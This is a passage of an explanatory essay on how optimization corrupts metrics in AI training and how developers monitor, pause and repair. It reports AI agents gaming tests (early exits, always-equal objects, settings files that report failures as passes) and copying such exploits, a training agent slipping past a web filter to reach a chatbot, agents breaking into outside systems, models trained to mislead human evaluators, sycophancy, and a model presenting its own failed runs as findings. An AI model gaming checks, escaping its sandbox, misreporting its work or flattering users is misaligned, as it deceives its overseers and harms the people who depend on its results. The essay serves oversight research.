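With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, the second and third methods eliminated the decline in the gold score. Averaging failed to do so when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With reinforcement learning, the stricter methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. With a single reward model, removing the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

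These results may be too favorable. The gold score again came from a model, so any flaws that model shared with the five went uncounted. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and found more limited benefits. They also built ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, which made the graders more diverse. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. In one summarization task, the chosen summaries beat those of the unoptimized model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members did not.

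But even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent several tricks. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, it wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When they trained a summarizer for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and vague and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. All the reward models had learned similar associations, so they made the same kinds of mistakes outside the range of their training data.

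*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes the limit mathematically. In the simplest case, each grader's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. Averaging J graders leaves an error with variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Adding graders shrinks only the second term. The graders' disagreement depends only on u, so it can be close to zero even when the shared error is very large.

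No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all the graders share. If five graders all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of the answer's quality. When a search picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected overstatement of that answer's quality is at most proportional to the square root of log K, provided the errors have no heavy tails. Going from ten answers to a million raises that limit by a factor of about 2.4. Adding graders can't bring the limit below a level set by their shared error.

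In Afrin and Shihab's own experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and overstated the quality of its picks less. However, it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have done so for about 37%. None of the more complex ways to combine the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. The answers came from a small model that was usually wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger systems.

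### Mixing kinds of evidence

If graders of one kind share their errors, a developer can combine different kinds. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that manages a hospital pharmacy's stock. The hospital can run the program on test orders, count the boxes on the shelves and ask the pharmacists. A language model might overrate the program because of confident comments in its code, but those comments wouldn't affect the box count. If the errors of three such checks had a correlation of only 0.1, the checks would count as 2.5 independent graders, more than any number of graders whose errors had a correlation of 0.5.

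We can't assume a figure like 0.1, though, and it may not hold once an agent optimizes for all three checks. If the agent can edit the stock database where people enter their box counts, one change can corrupt the program's report, the count and the numbers on the pharmacists' screens. The checks therefore need separate channels as well as separate methods. Some problems, such as a leak of patients' data, could also fall outside all three checks.

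Different kinds of evidence can also contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on math problems but at −0.21 on open-ended requests, where an answer that one judge scored higher tended, if anything, to score slightly lower with the other. A known answer can settle a disagreement about a math problem but not about an open-ended request, so Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing a judge with a different kind of measure, such as an exact check, wherever one exists.

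There is some evidence that a different kind of indicator catches faking that similar ones miss. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with a large reward model trained on the same preference data and with a general language model that had never seen those data. The language model revealed more reward hacking. OWE-Bench's hidden cases also exposed programs that only fitted the visible examples.

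But counting boxes and interviewing pharmacists takes days, so in practice developers train on scores from fast automatic graders and keep the slower evidence as a held-out measure.

### How a held-out measure leaks

A developer can optimize for a held-out measure without training on it. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, scores each on a secret test of 400 questions and releases the one with the highest score. Suppose also that every version would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions, and that chance affects each score independently. Chance typically moves a score by about 2.3 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 74%. The released version is no better than the others and would score about 70% on a fresh test.

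Choosing among finished models is best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of answers. If the only error is luck, a longer test solves most of the problem. With 40,000 questions, the winner's expected advantage from luck falls below half a point. But if the test has a systematic flaw, such as a judge that overrates long answers, a longer test more reliably picks the model that benefits most from the flaw, because luck no longer hides which one writes the longest answers.

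The leak grows when the developer reacts to the results. An engineer who tries a change, keeps it if the secret score rises and repeats this a hundred times gradually fits the model to the test, even if nobody on the team has read any of its questions. Afrin and Shihab extend their limits to this kind of search, but only if the graders' errors still meet the same assumptions after every earlier result as they did at the start. The limits don't cover cases where a model and its training keep changing together until that condition fails.

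Using the measure only to reject bad models doesn't avoid the problem, because a company can retry until a flawed model passes. Suppose a check catches a certain flaw 95% of the time, and a company whose model fails makes a small change that doesn't affect the flaw and tries again. If the attempts are independent, the flawed model has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The company may then sincerely believe it has fixed the flaw.

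The leak gets smaller if developers see the result less often and in less detail. NAEP had this protection partly by accident. It tested each subject only every few years and gave no scores for individual schools. Klein and colleagues regretted the lack of school scores because it limited their analysis, but it also meant that no principal could try five teaching methods and keep the one with the best NAEP result. An evaluator of AI systems could similarly test a company's models once a year and report one overall figure. This would prevent the company from using the figure to choose between versions, but also from using it to find out which version had gone wrong.

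## Does a fast optimizer outrun the repair of its metric?

A yearly check is useful only if little faking can spread between checks. In schools, tricks used to spread slowly. Suppose a teacher discovers that a state exam gives high marks to any essay with a certain memorized opening. Colleagues hear about it at a conference, teach it the following year and see the results that summer. By then the examiners have read thousands of identical openings and can change the marking guide before the next exam.

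The examiners have then completed one repair loop. An AI system with access to the scores could try thousands of openings in an afternoon. Whether the exam stays useful would depend on how much faster the examiners can repair it.

### Finding time and repair time

Let F be the average time an optimizer needs to find the next exploit, and R the average time people need to repair the metric afterwards. If the search starts again after each repair, the metric works for F on average and is then compromised for R, so it is compromised for a fraction R/(F + R) of the time.

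| Illustrative case | Time to find (F) | Time to repair (R) | Share of time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow optimizer, slow repair | 24 months | 6 months | 20% |
| Fast optimizer, slow repair | 1 week | 26 weeks | 96% |
| Fast optimizer, fast repair | 1 week | 1 day | 12.5% |

The fast optimizer finds exploits about a hundred times as quickly as the slow one, but with one-day repairs the metric works more of the time than it did before. The share of time it works depends only on the ratio of F to R, so speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change that share.

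The formula assumes that the search stops during repairs, which is optimistic. If the search continues and one team fixes exploits one at a time, the metric is compromised for a share R/F of the time, as long as R is smaller than F. This raises the share from 20% to 25% in one case and from 12.5% to 14% in the other. If an exploit takes one week to find and 26 weeks to repair, the team never catches up, because about 26 new exploits appear while it fixes one.

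The formula may also overstate the share, since each repair can make the next exploit harder to find. If every repair doubled F, an optimizer that first needed one week to find an exploit would need 32 weeks after five repairs. With 26-week repairs, the share would fall from 96% to 45%.

The share also doesn't measure how often the metric breaks. If each search takes a week and each repair takes a day, there are about 46 exploits a year, compared with one every 30 months in the slow case. If each exploit does lasting damage, the faster cycle could be worse despite its lower share. In training, for example, patching a test stops it from rewarding an exploit but doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

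### How exploits spread between agents

A group of AI agents can find exploits faster than one agent, even if none of them is especially good at it. If a single agent needs 100 days on average, 100 agents searching independently would find the first exploit in about a day, and the others could then copy it.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents copy reward hacking. The researchers first trained small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on programming problems whose tests were easy to fool. A program could end the test early with a signal that meant success, return an object that counted as equal to any answer, or add a settings file that reported failures as passes. The researchers had also used synthetic documents to teach the models facts about the testing software.

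They then showed programs from two of these models to 14 other models, which had to solve different problems. They counted an exploit as copied only if the new program contained one of the three tricks, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

The results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 52% of its programs after seeing three programs from a small Qwen model that favored the settings file, and in 85% after seeing ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 69% and 77%, while Claude Opus 5 stayed between 15% and 18%. Seven of the 14 models never exceeded 1.1% in this experiment, including GPT-5.5, which was certainly capable of copying the exploit. Models were less likely to copy an exploit that ended the test early, perhaps because a settings file, unlike a sudden exit, looks like an ordinary part of a test.

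A low exploit rate on the first attempt did not always mean a model was safe. When a program failed, Hu and colleagues showed the model the error report and let it try again. GPT-5.5 then used an exploit in about 15% of these cases if it had seen three of the Qwen model's programs, and in about 25% if it had seen ten. Exploits also spread through plans written in ordinary language. When the small Qwen model wrote the plans, all 13 models tested as programmers used an exploit at least occasionally.

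Whether an exploit spreads depends on a growth factor, like the reproduction number of a disease. Suppose 1% of the shared programs contain an exploit and each agent reads five shared programs. About 5% of agents then see an exploit. If a tenth of those agents copy it, 0.5% of all new programs contain a working exploit. On hard problems, where only 25% of attempts succeed honestly, exploits make up about 2% of the passing programs, twice their original share. If 80% succeeded honestly, the share would fall to about 0.6%. In general, the factor is k·θ/u, where k is the number of programs each agent reads, θ is the chance of copying an exploit after seeing one, and u is the honest success rate. Rare exploits spread when the factor is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

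The experiment roughly matched this. Across all problems, honest solutions usually diluted the exploits as programs passed from agent to agent. On hard problems, however, exploits often persisted after their source had left. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more of them over time, as the code comments included more frequent and more persuasive justifications for the trick. In a separate test, AI managers that assigned work partly by past test results often favored the cheating agent. This would expose more of the other agents to its code.

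Hu and colleagues measured how models copy exploits, not how they discover them. Models that had only read the synthetic documents, or only gone through the training, spread almost nothing. So the study doesn't show how long a model needs to invent an exploit, but it suggests that the time until the first discovery matters much more than the average time per agent.

### When new tests take longer to build

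Repair can also get slower as models improve, because somebody has to write tests that are still hard enough. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Each new task therefore needs an estimate of how long people take, and a single human attempt at a 200-hour task takes five working weeks.

In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By March, the strongest models were completing nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

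The rate of AI progress is easier to measure than the current level of ability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR can therefore predict fairly well when it will need harder tests. It is less certain what a model can do today, and a safety rule that applies above a certain level of ability depends on that estimate.

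*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

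When a model outgrows a test, the evaluator has to write a better one, just as after an exploit, even though the model hasn't faked anything. The result on evaluation design is therefore probably the most relevant one for the repair loop. An AI system that could write good tests would let measurers speed up along with optimizers, but METR's staff could not yet hand this work over to AI. That may change soon, since METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

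### How quickly can developers repair a test?

A repair can be quick when the goal is easy to check. Hu and colleagues blocked all three of their exploits with a stricter test, which ran each program separately and compared its answers as plain text. Thaman's hardened test environments had also prevented most exploits. But a patch covers only the exploits its author thought of. Some of the Qwen programs passed even the strict test, mostly because they had stored the expected answers.

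Hu and colleagues also tried repairs that don't depend on a list of known tricks. Asking each model to review its own code lowered the exploit rate for every model they tested, though most models still produced some exploits. Separate AI reviewers blocked most exploits, but most reviewers accepted more of them when told that the program had passed the weak test. Reviewers that let almost no exploits through also rejected some genuine solutions, so a faster repair can introduce new errors.

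Automated review can help people notice problems sooner. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors training runs and evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools. The system looks for behavior such as unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the case looks serious and staff can't rule out a violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the run. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

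An alert is only the start of a repair. OpenAI introduced these measures after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then spent weeks working on stronger barriers around its training environments, and in mid-August a significant number of jobs were still on hold. In the formula, R includes all of that time and any time before the first alert.

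### Ways to slow the optimizer

Developers can also keep the ratio favorable by limiting the search, for example with a KL penalty of strength λ, which keeps a model close to its original answers. At the best compromise between score and penalty, the probability of each answer is its original probability times e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gives a certain fake answer once in 10,000 tries, and that answer scores 5 points while all others score zero. With λ = 1, its probability rises to about 1.5%. With λ = 0.5, it rises to 69%. A penalty can therefore hold back a rare exploit, but a weaker penalty or a higher-scoring exploit can undo most of the protection. The penalty also holds back a brilliant, honest answer just as much if it has the same rarity and score.

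Developers can instead stop training early. For best-of-n sampling, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that stopping halfway to the peak gives 75% of the maximum gain in the gold score, while going twice as far as the peak leaves no gain. Stopping too early therefore loses much less than stopping too late, though developers still have to estimate where the peak is. Gao and colleagues also found that adding a penalty in reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping.

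A quantilizer limits each choice rather than the training. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts with a collection of mostly safe actions, such as plans that careful people might suggest, ranks them by score, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. If one plan in 100,000 is a high-scoring disaster, the chance of picking a disaster is at most one in 1,000. A system that always picked the highest-scoring plan might pick a disaster every time.

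The drawback is getting a typical top-1% plan instead of the best one. The risk also accumulates. Over 1,000 independent choices at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The guarantee also depends on how safe the plans in the original collection are, and in a situation people have never faced, nobody may know which plans are safe.

Staged release slows the spread of a model after training. A company can let a small group use it first, look for faking, and widen access only after fixing the problems it finds. This limits the damage from each exploit, but it delays the benefits, and a small group may never run into a rare problem. It also doesn't slow optimization before the first stage.

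OpenAI used a checkpoint of this kind in September, when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

### OpenAI's pause

A company can also stop the optimizer while it makes repairs. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It says the new security requirements were very costly and delayed its research.

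The September pause followed a clear case of faking. On September 20, an agent in training had to identify the author of some text using blog posts and biographical information. It was not allowed to use the live internet. When its ordinary searches failed, it found a gap in the filter on web address lookups and used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France.

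罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Beijing News*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. A later review found that the monitoring had missed earlier attempts to reach outside services, and that the system for spotting unusual lookup requests didn't cover this training environment.

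OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its newest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards in place since training resumed on October 1. The most advanced training now takes place without internet access. A run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI had also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such run.

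Detection took 15 minutes and stopping the run took two and a half hours, but training resumed only 11 days after the incident, and OpenAI expected a full review of its agents' past misbehavior to take months. The new system's 35-second halt is a big improvement, but the September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so the new system needs regular tests. It also can't stop behavior that the monitoring misses.

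Pausing an optimizer while its metric is repaired stops it from optimizing a compromised metric but leaves it idle. If it finds an exploit after every week of running and each repair takes 26 weeks, it would be idle 96% of the time. With one-day repairs, it would be idle only 12.5% of the time. Routine pauses are therefore practical only if repairs are already fast. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it didn't need to slow down. In September, however, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

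### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will adopt AI slowly enough for people to find problems and adapt. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences.

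They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of total working hours. These figures are more than two years old, but the broader point still has some support in late 2026, because models remain weaker at work whose success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

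AI companies are the clearest exception. They can use a new model for their own research before anyone else has it, and the same article mentions METR's finding that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. The scores that developers use in training are the proxies under the heaviest optimization pressure, and they don't depend on adoption by hospitals or courts.

Adoption can also be slow the first time and fast afterwards. A school district might take five years to approve an automated essay marker, with committees, trials and training for teachers. Unless the contract required new trials, the supplier could then replace the model behind it every few months.

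Institutions may also have to deal with AI systems they never adopted. 罗 reports that an OpenAI agent entered a system connected to Australia's public health insurance without authorization in June 2026, and that OpenAI did not notify the government until September. This was a security breach, not a faked metric, but a measurer would face the same delay in starting repairs if an outside agent altered its records.

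## Can human judgment still see the gap between score and goal?

People can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for. Suppose a school system rewards schools for their pupils' essay marks. An examiner may recognize that a pupil memorized an essay. An inspector can ask why a weak school suddenly has top marks. A teacher can refuse an order to hand out the exam question in advance, or quietly go on teaching pupils to write.

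The examiner gives the score, the inspector reviews it, and the teacher does the work it is meant to measure. An AI model can learn what examiners like and can produce more work than inspectors have time to read. If it replaces the teacher, there may be nobody left in the classroom to object when the score no longer reflects the goal.

Human judgment was never a perfect safeguard, because the people who work under a metric can fake the figures as well as expose the faking. English hospital staff and Ethiopian health workers helped fake their own figures, while New York police officers told interviewers that the official fall in crime was exaggerated.

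### When models learn what scorers like

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model to win human scorers' approval affects the scorers' judgment. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could check whether people's verdicts were correct.

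The rewards used in training imitated human judgment. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after the training.

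| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

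The models barely got better at the tasks. Evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than guessing, which would be wrong half the time with two possible answers.

This makes approval much less informative. Suppose a model is right half the time and people approve 70% of its correct answers. If they also approve 41% of its wrong answers, 63% of the approved answers are correct. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, only 52% are, which is barely better than the 50% they would get by approving answers at random.

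Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setup, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flaws in the imitated judgment therefore seem to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

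The models had roughly 7 billion parameters and are now very outdated, so these percentages don't tell us how often people misjudge current ones. The time limits also matter, because a passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The answer key for these questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could find the right answers, but not in three minutes.

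### The GPT-4o episode

A similar problem affected ChatGPT in 2025. On Friday, April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term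 feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

Human testers came closer than the metrics to catching sycophancy in an OpenAI model before its launch. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but none of the tests that decided the launch tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though their concern was mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

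In this case people did see part of the gap between score and goal, but OpenAI didn't give their judgment enough weight to stop the launch. It then committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good. Testers' vague impressions will sometimes be wrong, so this rule will sometimes delay a good model. It also works only if managers follow it when a competitor is about to release something better.

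The fault became clear within a weekend because it was conspicuous. A model that gave slightly too agreeable medical advice might please its users for much longer before anyone noticed the fault.

More recent evidence on people's judgment is mixed. The research group Epoch AI found in *Our latest work* that American adults correctly identified AI-made images about 71% of the time for early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, for models released since 2025. Recognizing a fake photograph is a different skill from recognizing bad advice, but these results show that a once-useful human check can quickly stop working.

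Users can still recognize some models that score better with AI graders than with people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He reports that most feedback on the model was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. This is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, but their dissatisfaction was visible within weeks despite the model's excellent benchmark scores.

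### Can reviewers still find the faults?

A reviewer can take longer than a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can also look at how someone produced the work and compare it with a standard. Epoch AI tested this kind of review on its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It then graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

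*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The faults were serious enough that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

One of the faults shows why review takes effort. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to know how such experiments work and ask why so many runs returned no answer.

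Other faults were more a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Another organization might have accepted the cluttered chart, but Epoch's graders didn't reject everything. They removed one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

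In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six met its employee standard, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

This is good evidence that skilled people can still see faults that benchmark scores don't reflect, even in the work of the best models. However, Epoch's staff were unusually well placed to review this work, because they do these jobs themselves and had only a few tasks to grade.

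Most organizations will have much more to review. Suppose an agent writes a report every ten minutes, day and night, and a careful review takes an hour. The agent writes 144 reports a day, and one reviewer can read eight in a working day, or fewer than 6%. The organization can hire more reviewers, accept a small sample or make each review shorter. Shorter reviews are the riskiest choice because they bring back the time limits under which Wen's evaluators failed.

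Reviewers can also read a model's transcript, which sometimes includes the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and uses an AI monitor as an additional check. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. It warns that both checks may become less effective as models improve.

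Epoch's reviewers learned to recognize good work by doing it. If organizations stop employing beginners because AI writes the first drafts, they may eventually run out of people who can review those drafts.

### Workers who can object

Most institutions have needed many people to carry out their decisions, which gave those people some influence over those decisions. A hospital can't run a harmful scheme to shorten its waiting list if the nurses won't take part. Workers also do useful things that no metric rewards, such as comforting a frightened patient.

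*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies this idea to whole societies. It argues that people keep institutions serving human interests partly through explicit controls, such as votes and laws, and partly by taking part in them, an effect it calls implicit alignment. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does their work, that reason weakens, and the explicit controls may weaken too.

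This can happen without anyone planning it, as each company replaces workers because its competitors do and each ministry automates to save money. Kulveit and colleagues think such steps could together cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any AI system trying to take power. They expect that preventing this will require international coordination, regulation and a lot of new research.

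*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a weak point, because people who are losing influence still have some left. Workers can strike, voters can demand limits, and customers can leave. A gradual process gives them more time to do so than a sudden one.

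OpenAI briefly paused training twice in 2026, but it did so after security incidents that were impossible to overlook. A slow loss of influence might not cause similar alarm, especially if the published metrics keep improving. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice and act while they still can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful way to judge this. Delegating work to AI reduces human influence if people become dependent on the systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them. A tax office that could return to human assessors within a month is much safer than one that has dismissed them all.

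A metric can lose this protection long before society does, perhaps as soon as one hospital replaces the clerks who record its waiting times with AI. Suppose 200 clerks are ordered to falsify the records, and each has a 1% chance of reporting the order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If 200 copies of one model do the work and all react the same way, the chance is 1%.

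The clerks' figure is too high in practice, since people often stay silent because their colleagues do. The comparison can also favor the AI system. If its developer has successfully trained it to refuse and report such orders, all 200 copies will refuse, which makes them more dependable than any human workforce. But the protection then depends on one company's training instead of many people's consciences, and a single flaw would affect every copy.

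### AI assistance for human judges

If people lack the time or skill to judge AI work, other AI systems could help. One method is critique, in which a model lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person checks them. This is quicker than searching from scratch because the person knows where to look. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and each has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes to a human judge.

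In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate by having human judges answer questions about passages that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. The questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The result is encouraging, but the two experiments used different models, time limits and instructions, so it doesn't show that debate would have helped Wen's evaluators.

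Debate works best when the judge can check the honest side's evidence. Khan's debaters could quote the passage, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Judges can check much less in a dispute about whether a ten-year economic plan will work. Debate also fails if both models share a mistake, since neither will point it out.

Another problem with critiques is false alarms. Suppose 10% of programs are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it flags 80 faulty ones and 180 good ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. A tired reviewer may start to ignore them, but a reviewer who trusts every warning will reject a lot of good work.

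Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, it did hardly better than chance on programs that had become misleading through ordinary approval training. An assistant that catches planted faults may therefore still miss misleading errors that arise from ordinary training.

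### Can models report their own shortcuts?

A model has information that reviewers lack, because it took every step of the work, but asking the model is not a reliable way to get that information. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to train models to be more forthcoming. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, called a confession. The reward for the main answer depends on many things, including correctness, style and helpfulness, while the reward for the confession depends only on honesty. If the model admits that it broke an instruction, the reward for the confession rises and the reward for the answer doesn't fall.

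The reward for confessing must be separate from the reward for the answer, because a single combined reward would penalize honesty. Suppose a faked answer earns 10 points if nobody notices and none if the model confesses. A model trained on that reward learns not to confess. With a separate reward of, say, 2 points for an honest confession, the model can keep the 10 points and earn 2 more by admitting the faking.

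According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks and added confession training 25% of the time. In one case, the model had to write sentences of particular lengths. It labeled them with incorrect word counts, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke a rule and then hid the violation in 4.4% of cases. That rate combines misbehavior and concealment, so on its own it doesn't show how likely the model is to confess after breaking a rule. The model would have hidden about 9% of its violations if it broke a rule in half of all cases, but 44% if it broke one in a tenth of cases.

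When a model was trained with a weak judge, its confessions became more accurate as it got better at tricking the judge with its main answers. So, at least in this experiment, a model can learn to game a proxy and to report doing so at the same time.

A confession doesn't prevent the fault it reports, and someone still has to read it and act. Confessions also can't reveal a fault that the model doesn't detect, for example because it has misinterpreted the rules. The method also needs a grader that can tell honest confessions from dishonest ones. If the grader makes mistakes, training may teach the model to write whatever the grader accepts as honest.

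### Rewarding plans that people approve

Developers can also use approval in place of some of the outcomes they normally reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method that prevents a model from being rewarded for setting up a later success.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model chooses each action to maximize

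reward now + expected later rewards.

With MONA, it maximizes only

reward now + an overseer's approval now.

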